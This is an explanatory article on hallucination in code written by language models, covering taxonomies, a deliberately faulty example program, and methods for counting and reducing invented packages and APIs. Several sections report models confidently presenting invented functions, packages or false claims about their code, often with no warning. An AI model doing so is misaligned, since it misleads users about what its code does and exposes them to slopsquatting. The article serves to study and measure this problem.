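# Reducing hallucination in code written by large language models

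## What counts as a hallucination in generated code

Code written by large language models has many of the same faults as human code, such as a loop that stops one step early or a rare case left unhandled. It also has faults peculiar to the models. A generated program may call a library function that has never existed, import a package that nobody has published, or include a comment that claims a speed no algorithm can reach. Researchers call this code hallucination, a term borrowed from work on invented facts in generated prose. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that most kinds of bug in generated code also occur in hand-written code. It treats hallucination as the kind particular to AI, though it acknowledges overlap with the other kinds.

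The overlap matters in practice. A remedy for invented functions does little for a miscounted loop, and published figures often lump the two together.

### How a model comes to write a name that does not exist

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of an identifier or a bracket. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

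$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

That product is calculated without checking any list of functions that exist. A high value shows that the answer fits the patterns of the training data, but Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that this is not evidence that the answer is true.

Because names usually span several tokens, a model can give a plausible invented name a higher probability than the real one. Suppose a library opens spreadsheets with a function named `ingest_sheet`, while most other libraries use names that begin with `read`. After the library's name and a dot, a model might give `read` a probability of 0.5 and then `_sheet` 0.6, so the invented `read_sheet` gets 0.30. The real name might get 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These numbers are made up, but the pattern shows in real output. *When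 LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) compared invented names for crates, as Rust programmers call their packages, with the names of real ones. About 86% were within five single-character edits of a real crate, and a third only lacked a hyphen, as in `httpresponse` for `http-response`. Earlier work on Python and JavaScript had found nearly half of the invented names six or more edits away, so near misses don't account for all invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that Python's mixture of naming styles gives models more ways to combine familiar parts into a wrong name.

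A model can produce some correct package names for a field and still fail to distinguish them from incorrect ones. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B had to suggest Python packages for working with ECMWF weather-forecasting tools. It listed `cffi` and `iris`, which exist, alongside `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist as Python packages.

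In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on how often a model generates errors. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges validity, up to correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. When facts follow no pattern, no classifier can do well, so the model generates errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Package names seem to be a mixed case, because their spelling follows patterns, but whether anyone ever published a given well-formed name is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday.

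That proof makes no use of next-word prediction, so it also corrects the common explanation that models hallucinate because they write one token at a time. Errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all. Later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for a piece of code, grade the same way. A reply that the requested function does not exist scores zero, just as a fabrication does.

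### Packages, candidates and pass@k

A library's API is the set of functions, classes and parameters it offers to other programs. Programmers distribute libraries as packages through a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and an installer fetches each package from there by name. A package hallucination is a reference to a package that the registry does not hold. It also creates a security risk, because an attacker can register the invented name (slopsquatting). Checking import lines directly against the registry's list gives false alarms, because a package's import name can differ from its install name. For example, a programmer installs `PyYAML` but writes `import yaml`.

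Since picking tokens normally involves chance, a model can answer one request many times with different programs. Each of them is a candidate. The usual score for code models, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k candidates passes all the tests for a problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the estimator that is now standard. They generate n candidates per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that pass. The estimate for one problem is below, and pass@k is its average over all problems:

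$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-c-i}{n-i}$$

The product is the chance that k candidates drawn from the n are all failures. With ten candidates of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or about 0.53. Raising the single-candidate failure rate to the power k and subtracting the result from one gives 0.51 here, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns that the n candidates must be independent answers to the same prompt, and that using the number of test cases as n computes a different quantity.

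The original experiment used HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with about eight tests each. The Codex model solved 28.8% of them with one candidate per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Both figures are out of date, but the gap between them still explains why people sample many candidates. However, pass@k assumes that someone already has tests to identify a correct one.

### Hallucination and error

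Under pass@k, a candidate that calls an invented function and a candidate that stops a loop one step early both simply count as wrong. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate them by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. If so, the fault is a code error; otherwise it is a hallucination. Their example of a code error is a quicksort with a wrong partition bound, since the algorithm is real and only the bound needs fixing. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination because that module does not exist and the only fix is to import something else. They also classify as a hallucination a program that claims to factor numbers by the "Jordan-Perron breakthrough", a method nobody has discovered.

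This test is useful because it points to the remedy. Debugging and better tests can fix an error, but fixing a hallucination requires outside information, such as a registry, a library's documentation or a theorem. The test also covers code that uses only real functions and runs without crashing, but comes with a false claim about it in a comment, a function name or the accompanying explanation. Such cases made up 43% of the hallucinations in the benchmark that Dasu and colleagues built from impossible requests. Unit tests check what a program does, so they can pass even when the claim is false.

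Some faulty code is hard to classify as either an error or a hallucination. When a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose, Dasu and colleagues call it an error if the function could satisfy the request under some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behavior that the function lacks. The same line of code can therefore be either, depending on the prose around it. Misspellings are also hard to classify. Gao and colleagues class `pritn("Hello")` as a mistake and a confident call to a nonexistent `calculateSquareRoot()` as a hallucination. But `pritn` is a legal Python name, so it fails only at run time, with the same undefined-name error as an invented function. For package names, the distinction between a misspelling and an invention hardly matters, because the installer requests the exact name in the code from the registry, even if it is only missing a hyphen.

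Other definitions differ in which errors they count. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts any conflict with existing libraries, APIs or context supplied by the user, but excludes syntax errors, which it treats as the equivalent of bad grammar. It includes passing the wrong type of data to a real function, an error that a perfect debugger could often fix. *CodeTD* (2026) uses a much broader definition that covers any program that does not solve the task, on the grounds that users care about the outcome whatever the cause. It reports that about 78% of incorrect programs contain logical errors. A tool could therefore halve hallucinations in this sense without removing any invented names, so anyone judging such a tool needs to know the definition to interpret the reported reduction.

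### Three taxonomies

Tian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CodeHalu*, define hallucination by execution. Code that looks correct, or at least plausible, hallucinates if it cannot run as expected or fails to meet the stated requirements. They ran programs by 17 models against the test cases of APPS, a collection of programming problems, recorded how each one failed, and kept the patterns that recurred across models. From 18 such patterns they formed four categories:

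- **Mapping:** the code confuses types or structures, for example by reading a list index that is not there.
- **Naming:** it uses undefined variables, nonexistent attributes or modules that will not import.
- **Resource:** it exhausts memory or stack depth, overflows a number or mishandles the end of an iteration.
- **Logic:** it returns wrong answers or, at the extreme, collapses into repetition and gibberish.

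This scheme treats errors, meaning faults that stop a program, as a subset of hallucinations, whereas Dasu and colleagues keep the two separate. The choice of scheme has a large effect on the numbers. GPT-4 at the time failed in the expected way on 86% of the samples chosen to provoke wrong logic and on 0.6% of those chosen to provoke faulty imports. These rates are out of date, but the contrast shows how much an average over all categories can reflect plain wrong answers.

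Tian and colleagues identify hallucinations by what happens when code runs. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead requires an explicit conflict with an established fact, one that a reader can see without working through the logic. For example, one of its tasks defines a number sequence whose value at position 1 is 3. A program that sets this value to 1 counts as a hallucination. Another program matches every stated value but reads a list element before creating it, which counts as a reasoning error.

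Annotators applied this rule to 3,120 programs, written by five models for HumanEval and for CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real open-source projects. This produced three main categories with 12 subcategories. Of the hallucinations, 39.6% conflicted with the requirements, 34.9% conflicted with knowledge, mainly of libraries and projects, and 25.5% were inconsistencies within the code, such as undefined variables. Seventy-one programs with a hallucination passed their tests. Of the 1,962 programs that failed, 899 contained no hallucination, so even a perfect hallucination filter would have missed nearly half of the failures in this sample.

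In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study hallucinations at the level of the repository, the full set of files in a project. They sort hallucinations by where the contradicted information is recorded. Conflicts with task requirements make up 43.5%. Conflicts with factual knowledge (31.9%) involve public facts, as when a model passes a nonexistent `year` parameter to Python's `datetime.timedelta`. Conflicts with project context (24.6%) involve facts found only in the project's own files, as when a model called `generate_default_schema()` where the project defined `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. This division helps in deciding what to put in a prompt, since public documentation can correct the `timedelta` error but not the schema error. The task-requirements category is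 broad, however, because it counts any failure to meet a functional requirement, including ordinary bugs.

These schemes classify redundant code, meaning repeated, unused or needless code, in different ways. Tian and colleagues count only runaway repetition, which they put under logic, so they don't count an unused block in a program that passes its tests. Liu and colleagues put redundant code under code inconsistency in its own category, "useless statements", which accounts for 6.6% of hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues put it under violated non-functional requirements, the usually unwritten expectations about speed, style and maintenance. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists it as "code smell" under code quality.

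There is a good case for not calling redundant code hallucination. An unused loop doesn't refer to anything fictional, and a programmer can delete it without looking anything up. Liu and colleagues say that useless statements seldom cause actual errors, but their data are mixed. Of the programs with statements that never run, 57% passed their tests, about the same rate as programs with no hallucination, though this rests on only about seven cases. Of the programs with statements that run but have no effect, about 5% passed. Those statements may not have caused the failures, but may instead mark where the model strayed from the task. It seems cleaner to count redundant code separately and treat it as a hint that the code nearby should be checked.

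### One program, four faults

The program below contains an example of each kind. The package name is one of ten that *Names Can Hurt* (2026) made up to see whether a coding model would install them.

```python
from pathlib import Path
import fastyamlparser                        # 1

def mean_of_last(path, n):
    """Return the mean of the last n numbers in a YAML list."""
    lines = Path(path).read_lines()          # 2
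    scores = fastyamlparser.parse(lines)

    highest = None                           # 3
    for s in scores:
        highest = s if highest is None else max(highest, s)

    recent = scores[len(scores) - n + 1:]    # 4
    return sum(recent) / n
```

Line 1 imports a package that does not exist. Line 2 calls `read_lines`, which does not exist in Python's `Path` class, although `read_text` does. The block at 3 finds the highest score, but the later code never uses it. Line 4 starts one position too late and returns n − 1 numbers instead of n. The definitions classify these four cases as follows.

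| Fault | Perfect-debugger test | Tian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented package | Hallucination | Naming | Knowledge | Project context (environment) |
| 2. Invented method | Hallucination | Naming | Knowledge | Factual knowledge (API) |
| 3. Unused block | Neither; redundant code | Not counted | Code inconsistency | Task requirements (non-functional) |
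| 4. Off-by-one slice | Error | Logic | Not a hallucination | Task requirements (functional) |

All four definitions agree on the two inventions. The off-by-one bug is a hallucination for two of the three taxonomies.

The program's first run stops at line 1 with a `ModuleNotFoundError`. After the programmer switches to the real PyYAML package, the next run stops at line 2 with an `AttributeError`. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of plausible inventions, pairs each kind of fault with the error it raises: invented methods with `AttributeError`, missing modules with `ImportError` (the family that includes `ModuleNotFoundError`), nonexistent parameters with `TypeError` and undefined variables with `NameError`. Once line 2 is fixed, the program runs to the end but returns a wrong mean, which only a test with a known answer will expose. The block at 3 changes no result, so no test of the output will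 catch it. A simple check for unused variables may also miss it, because the loop reads `highest`.

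## Counting hallucinations before and after a change

To check a claim that a change halves hallucinations, an evaluator has to count them the same way with and without the change. This means using the same set of tasks, extracting every name the generated code uses but doesn't define, looking each one up, labeling those that remain unclear after the lookup, and reporting the rates with uncertainty intervals. An error at any step can easily be larger than the improvement.

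### From programs to a list of invented names

The tasks should resemble the work the model will do, and everything except the change under test should stay fixed. The choice of tasks has a large effect. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, invented packages were nearly twice as common across five models on prompts written by a language model as on questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

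Unclear tasks also inflate the count. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* traced apparent hallucinations in three benchmarks to their causes. In two of the benchmarks, over a third of these hallucinations came from requests that left the input or output ambiguous. For example, some requests mention only a "dataset", so the model writes code for a table while the tests supply a plain array.

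Extraction works best with a parser, since a text search also matches comments. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* parses import statements, reduces each to its top-level module, and finds install commands by pattern matching. It reads only the first package in a `pip install` command and skips requirements files, so it may undercount. For calls, the extractor must collect the function or method name and the names of any keyword arguments.

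A registry lookup can fail without showing whether a package exists. The same study recorded server errors and timeouts as unknown, and counted a name as absent only when two lookup methods agreed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It classified each name by whether it was registered when the model generated it, because someone may register an invented name later. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's training data ends, since the model can only have guessed the name. Either rule works if the same one is used before and after the change.

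Two kinds of false alarm are common. The first comes from standard-library modules such as `os` and `json`, which are real but mostly missing from the registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting these modules as invented raised Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points and reversed the order of two defenses whose corrected rates were almost equal. The second comes from packages whose import and install names differ, which inflated the rates in earlier versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Fixing this, along with some smaller errors, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

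Calls are harder to check than package names. To check `table.drop_blanks()`, a tool must work out what kind of object `table` is, then look for the method in the library version that the project uses. Static analyzers, which inspect code without running it, caught between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, depending on the model and benchmark. In a hand-checked sample of data-science problems, the analyzers flagged 56.7% of the hallucinations but only 37.6% for the right reason. The study's estimated upper limit for any static method is 48.5% to 77%, partly because Python objects change type as a program runs. Running the code against the real library catches many of the rest, but only on lines that execute.

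Similarity to a reference solution is a poor substitute for these lookups. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) tested CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs, on code that models had migrated between Android APIs. A snippet with a hallucination could score nearly 0.96 out of 1, so no threshold separated good code from bad.

### Labeling what no lookup can settle

A registry lookup can't show whether a comment makes a false claim about an algorithm. People have to label such cases, or a language model can judge them once people have checked its judgments. Either way, two people should independently label some of the same items. In the static-analysis study, two annotators both labeled the same third of the sample and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

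The hallucination rate measured by a judge is misleading when hallucinations are rare. The judge that Dasu and colleagues used flagged 42 of 45 hallucinations in a hand-labeled sample, a sensitivity of 93%. It wrongly flagged 5 of the other 93 responses, a specificity of 95%. If 5% of a pipeline's programs contained a hallucination, this judge would flag nearly 10% of all programs, and over half of those flags would be false alarms. If a change then halved the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only to about 7.6%.

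Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

They also give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates, which doesn't shrink as the judge labels more programs. In one of their examples, the judge is right on 90% of one class and 70% of the other, and it takes about 200 hand-labeled items to get the interval under ten points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge errs equally often on two systems. A change that makes code look tidier could cause more judging errors, so the hand-labeled sample should include output from both pipelines.

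### Mentions, programs and intervals

The mention-level rate is the share of references that are invented, and the program-level rate is the share of programs with at least one invented reference. Suppose 200 programs contain 1,000 package references, of which 40 are invented. The mention-level rate is 4% however the invented references are distributed. The program-level rate is 20% if 40 programs contain one each, but 5% if ten programs contain four each.

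A change can therefore improve one rate and leave the other unchanged. The program-level rate is closer to what a user experiences, since one missing package is enough to stop a program. But it falls when a model refuses more often, and it tends to rise with program length. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the model with the highest mention-level rate had the lowest program-level rate, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Some papers use a third measure, which takes the share of invented names for each prompt and averages those shares. For one small model recommending Rust packages, Djire and colleagues found that 63.1% of all names were invented but the average per prompt was 39.8%, because the longest lists also had the highest shares of invented names.

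Raw counts are a worse measure than any of these rates. In the same study, a method called nudging, in which a second model supplies tokens when the first is unsure, cut the number of invented Python packages by about four fifths. It cut the number of real packages almost as much, so the hallucination rate fell only from 24.7% to 21.3%. A report should therefore give the number of real references and the share of programs that pass their tests alongside the hallucination rate.

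Each rate also needs an interval. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ programs, the 95% Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 40 of 200 programs this gives about 15% to 26%. For 10 of 200 it gives about 3% to 9%.

The formula assumes independent observations, but mentions in the same program are not independent. A model that invents one package for a task often invents others to go with it. If every program in the example has five mentions and all the inventions fall in ten programs, the true standard error of the 4% rate is about 1.2 points, twice what the independent formula gives. Repeated runs of one task cause the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one benchmark. Resampling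 whole tasks, with all their programs and mentions, when computing the interval corrects for this. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this and also computes Wilson intervals.

Comparing two pipelines takes more data than most people expect. If each pipeline gets its own tasks, the number of programs needed from each is roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

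where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two program-level rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 programs per pipeline. A fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900, and so does a fall from 5% to 2.5%.

Running both pipelines on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because both tend to invent names on some of the same tasks. Suppose 9% of tasks produce an invented name only with the old pipeline and 4% only with the new one. The rate still falls by five points, but by Miller's paired formula 400 tasks are enough to detect the drop. McNemar's test then compares the 36 tasks that only the old pipeline failed with the 16 that only the new one failed, and ignores the other 348. Running each task several times also helps, but less than adding tasks. In one of Miller's examples,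 a second run of every task cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

### Requests that nobody can satisfy

Ordinary tasks rarely show how a model responds to a flawed request. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests in six programming languages, each with a note explaining why it cannot be satisfied. Some ask for something that cannot be done, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using constant memory. Others name a plausible package, compiler flag or library version that does not exist. A smaller group includes misspelled package names and altered versions of classic problems. The benchmark also has 91 solvable controls, made by changing an unsatisfiable request as little as possible, which expose a model that refuses everything.

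Seventeen open-weight models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each request once. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, received the explanatory note with every response, and its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a 138-response sample. That figure may be slightly high because every disagreement with the judge was rechecked during labeling.

On the unsatisfiable requests, 54% of responses were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The remaining 15% were sound in other ways, such as correcting a misspelled name. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Responses that expressed doubt but still provided the code counted as hallucinations, but two thirds of the hallucinations were complete code with no warning. Models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests, so there seems to be plenty of room to encourage refusal. They hallucinated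 on 5% of the controls, though judge error could explain part of that.

Larger models did much better on impossible tasks, but the improvement on invented names was smaller:

| Model size (parameters) | Impossible tasks | Plausible nonexistent names | Only npm packages and Rust crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

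The trend for nonexistent names as a whole was not statistically significant. Model size is also confounded with other differences, because the models up to 32 billion parameters ran with compressed weights. The cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and 120B, which belong to the same family. The larger model hallucinated slightly less on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) but no less on nonexistent names (80% against 79%). This is probably because textbooks repeat the theorems that rule out impossible tasks, whereas the training data contains no statement that a particular package was never published. MiniMax-M3 was an exception, with 31% on nonexistent names, but it reached its output limit without answering on 28 of the 361 prompts.

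Models also hallucinated more often on requests framed as examples for internal documentation (64%) than on requests from someone learning the language (43%), a gap of 21 points with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Each request appeared in only one framing, so this compares different requests, but the order of the framings held after adjusting for the type of request. Models noticed visible flaws far more often than invisible ones, hallucinating on 14% of misspelled package names and 94% of correctly spelled npm packages that did not exist.

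Of all the hallucinations, 47% would fail at installation, import or compilation. Another 43% would compile and run but carry a false claim. About three quarters of these came from impossible tasks, so the 43% figure depends heavily on the mix of requests. Even among requests for nonexistent names, 18% of hallucinations were of this second kind, because the model wrote ordinary working code, which a registry check would pass, and attached the fictional name to it.

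The requests were built to mislead, so none of these rates reflect everyday use. *Importing Phantoms* calls a hallucination "induced" when the prompt names the nonexistent package and "natural" when the model comes up with it unprompted. This benchmark mostly measures induced hallucinations, and only in open-weight models. It is a good test of whether a change makes a model more likely to refuse, provided the controls are also run, but it cannot show how often a developer's reasonable request will produce an invented import.

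### Testing a detector with Delulu

A hallucination detector needs examples whose labels are certain. *Delulu*, released in May 2026, supplies 1,951 of them in seven programming languages. Each example is a real file from GitHub with a short gap and two ways to fill it, the original code and a version with one invented element. The invented elements are 461 methods, 435 parameters, 478 imports and 577 undefined variables. Each example comes in a container, an isolated package of the code and its dependencies, where the original runs and the altered version fails with the expected kind of error. Three experts then reviewed the pairs.

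The detector sees both the original code and the altered version, and succeeds only if it accepts the original and rejects the alteration. Under this rule, a detector that flags everything scores zero and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Of the eight language models that *Delulu* tested as detectors, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 92.1% and GPT-4o-mini worst with 52.3%. Imports were the hardest type for five of the eight. Opus scored 83.4% on imports and 98.1% on undefined variables. This makes sense because a reader can find an undefined variable from the file alone but needs outside knowledge to spot a fake module. Newer models may well do better.

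The selection process favored pairs that at least one of four models had gotten wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex was one of those four and also one of the eight models tested, which may have lowered its score in the ranking. The benchmark also leaves out wrong logic, outdated functions and anything that depends on other files in a project. Some combinations of language and error type have very few examples, such as invented parameters in Python, with only 22.

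*Delulu* has one altered version for every original, whereas real code has far fewer hallucinations. Opus caught 93.8% of the alterations and wrongly rejected 1.8% of the originals. If 5% of the completions in a real project were hallucinated and those error rates carried over, about a quarter of Opus's flags would be false alarms. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore also run it on a sample of their own working code.

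### Removing one step at a time

Pipelines usually combine several remedies, such as smaller requests, documentation in the prompt, a registry check and a sandbox, so a lower rate for the whole pipeline does not show which of them helped. An ablation measures each step's effect by running the full pipeline and then running it again with one step removed at a time, on the same tasks and with the same model and sampling settings. If removing the documentation raises the program-level rate from 8% to 14%, the documentation lowers the rate by about six percentage points in that pipeline.

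All versions of the pipeline should have the same token budget, counting prompts, discarded candidates and repairs as well as the final answer. Otherwise a step may look useful only because it lets the model use more tokens. Suppose the full pipeline uses 12,000 tokens per task, 4,000 of them on documentation. The version without documentation should still get those 4,000 tokens, to generate extra candidates, for instance. If it then does equally well, the documentation was no better than sampling more candidates.

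Removing one step at a time can also make a useful step look worthless. A registry check and a sandbox without network access both stop a program that imports an invented package, so removing only one may change little even if removing both changes a lot. The design should therefore include a version with no remedies and versions that drop overlapping steps together. Each added comparison is another chance of a false positive, so the significance threshold needs an adjustment such as Holm's method, which Chandrahas includes in *evalci*.

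It also helps to run the full pipeline twice without changes and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test to detect changes in model behavior. If two identical runs differ by three points, a three-point gain from any single step is weak evidence of improvement. To test whether the counting procedure misses hallucinations, the evaluator can plant a known number of invented names in working programs and see how many it finds.

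## Whether longer output brings more invented APIs and redundant code

A longer program almost certainly contains more invented API calls in total, because it makes more calls. The evidence is much weaker that a model is more likely to invent a call late in a long output than early on, or that length itself causes hallucination, so that the same task written in fewer lines would contain fewer invented calls. The common argument for requesting code in short pieces, that models hallucinate more in long output, combines all three claims.

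### More calls, more chances

Suppose every call in a program has the same chance $p$ of naming something that does not exist, whatever the other calls do. A program with $n$ calls then contains at least one invention with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each API call independently has a 1% chance of being invented, the chance that a program contains at least one invented call is 9.6% with 10 calls, 39.5% with 50 and 63.4% with 100. For the 50-call program to have the same risk as the 10-call program, the chance per call would have to fall to about 0.2%.

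A study could therefore find invented APIs in four times as many 50-call programs as 10-call programs even if models don't get worse as they write. Splitting the 50 calls across five programs doesn't help by itself, because the chance of at least one invented API among them is still 39.5%. It helps only if it lowers the rate per call or makes the inventions easier to catch.

In practice, inventions cluster, because a program that imports an invented package usually then calls it. If calls came in groups of five that were either all real or all invented, a 50-call program would have only ten independent chances of an invention. The probability of at least one invented call would drop to 9.6%, although the expected number of invented calls would still be 0.5. Real program-level rates may therefore rise more slowly with length than the formula predicts.

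Pass rates fall as solutions get longer, roughly as they would if every line carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of Python problems. The table averages their results over all seven models. The last column gives a rough estimate of the pass rate if each line of the reference solution carried a risk of about 6%, a figure chosen to match the first row.

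| Problems | Lines in reference solution | API calls in reference solution | Average pass rate | Pass rate at constant risk per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (beginner exercises) | 6.1 | 1.8 | 69% | 69% |
| HumanEval+ | 11.3 | 3.4 | 67% | 50% |
| APPS+ introductory | 10.3 | 5.6 | 48% | 53% |
| APPS+ interview | 27.4 | 15.1 | 24% | 19% |
| APPS+ competition | 33.7 | 18.4 | 11% | 13% |

A constant risk of error per line roughly accounts for the drop, without assuming that the risk rises in longer programs. The fit is loose, though, and a failed test can come from any kind of bug. GPT-4, the best model in the group, solved 36% of the competition problems, more than the 28% that a constant risk would predict from its MBPP+ score.

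### Early calls and late calls

The available studies of output length report pass rates, repetition or syntax errors, but not whether later API calls in a program are more likely to be invented. Testing this would require numbering the calls in each program, looking each one up, and comparing the share of invented calls at different positions. The data for a first estimate may already exist, because *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu et al.) reports that its annotators recorded the position of each hallucination they found.

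Counting invented API calls by their position in a program could easily mislead. Only long programs have late calls, and long programs tend to solve harder tasks, so the comparison should be between early and late calls in the same program. Each invented name should count once, where it first appears, or a single bad import will look like a run of later failures. Imports also need a separate count, because Python programmers put them at the top of the file by convention, which makes invented packages look like an early problem.

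The closest evidence on where errors occur in a file concerns syntax errors. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models to write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing concurrent systems. In one version of the test, each model saw three worked examples and then wrote a whole file. Of the 650 files, 173 parsed. In the rest, the parser found the first error in the first third of 240 files, the middle third of 196 and the final third of 41.

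Those counts make errors look like an early problem, but they include each file only once, at its first error. A more informative measure is the share of files still clean at the start of each third that failed within it, which was 37%, 48% and then 19%. The risk therefore rose and then fell, though the fall may not be real, since the files still clean by the final third probably came from better models and easier specifications.

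The pattern reversed when models were given the first half of a file and had to complete it, and 89% of first errors fell in the middle and final thirds. This is to be expected, because the opening was already correct. Most of the errors were also grammar mistakes in a language with only a few hundred public examples, so they are weak evidence about invented functions in Python.

Dou and colleagues link longer generated code to syntax errors such as unmatched parentheses, but they base this on a comparison between harder and easier benchmarks. Incomplete syntax was also rare, affecting at most 3.5% of any model's answers on APPS+ and 0.6% on HumanEval+.

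### Falling attention to the prompt

Attention dilution is one proposed reason that code gets worse later in a long output. At each step, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which controls how much that token contributes to the next prediction. In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (ICML 2025), Tian and Zhang measured how much of this weight five code models gave to the user's prompt, and found that the share fell as the models wrote more code. A second measure of the prompt's influence, based on how strongly each input token affects the output, also fell. Tian and Zhang suggest that the models increasingly follow their own recent code, including its mistakes, and overlook what the user asked for.

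Some of this fall in attention to the prompt is unavoidable, because attention shares add up to one. If a model gave every token equal weight, a 100-token prompt would receive 50% of the attention after 100 tokens of code and 20% after 400. Later code can also legitimately depend on earlier code, for example when it reuses a variable defined three lines above. Only a fall steeper than this kind of baseline would be evidence of neglect, but Tian and Zhang report the raw share.

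Dilution also explains some faults better than others. It could well cause a model to drop a requirement, since the requirement is in the prompt. But models usually learn the names of library functions in training, so reduced attention to the prompt should cause invented calls mainly when the prompt contains documentation or project code.

Tian and Zhang's remedy strengthens the influence of a chosen part of the prompt, the anchored text, without retraining the model. At each step the model runs twice, once with the full prompt and once with meaningless placeholder tokens in place of the anchored text. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The difference between the two scores approximates the influence of the anchored text, and the method multiplies it by a strength $\omega$:

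$$\text{new score} = \text{masked score} + \omega \times (\text{full score} - \text{masked score})$$

A strength of 1 gives the ordinary output. In one of the paper's examples, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama failed to apply the condition that vowels had to be uppercase. As an invented example of the scores, `lower` might get 2.1 whether the condition is masked or visible, while `upper` gets 1.0 with it masked and 2.0 with it visible. The ordinary output would then be `lower`. At a strength of 1.25, the score for `upper` rises to 2.25, so the output changes to `upper`. Tian and Zhang found that 1.25 worked fairly well across models, while much higher values made the code worse.

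Tests of the method covered six models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The largest gain was 12.9 percentage points, which took DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 75.6% to 88.5% on HumanEval. The average gain was 5.5 points across HumanEval, MBPP and their versions with extra tests. On two harder benchmarks, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, it was less than two points. Generation took 1.27 times as long.

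Part of the gain comes from a second attempt. By default, anchoring switches on only after the model's first program fails the tests, and the ordinary model gets no retry. When Tian and Zhang applied anchoring to every task without consulting the tests, the average gain on HumanEval fell from about 7.4 points to 4.7. The smaller gain is the one to expect for a new request without tests.

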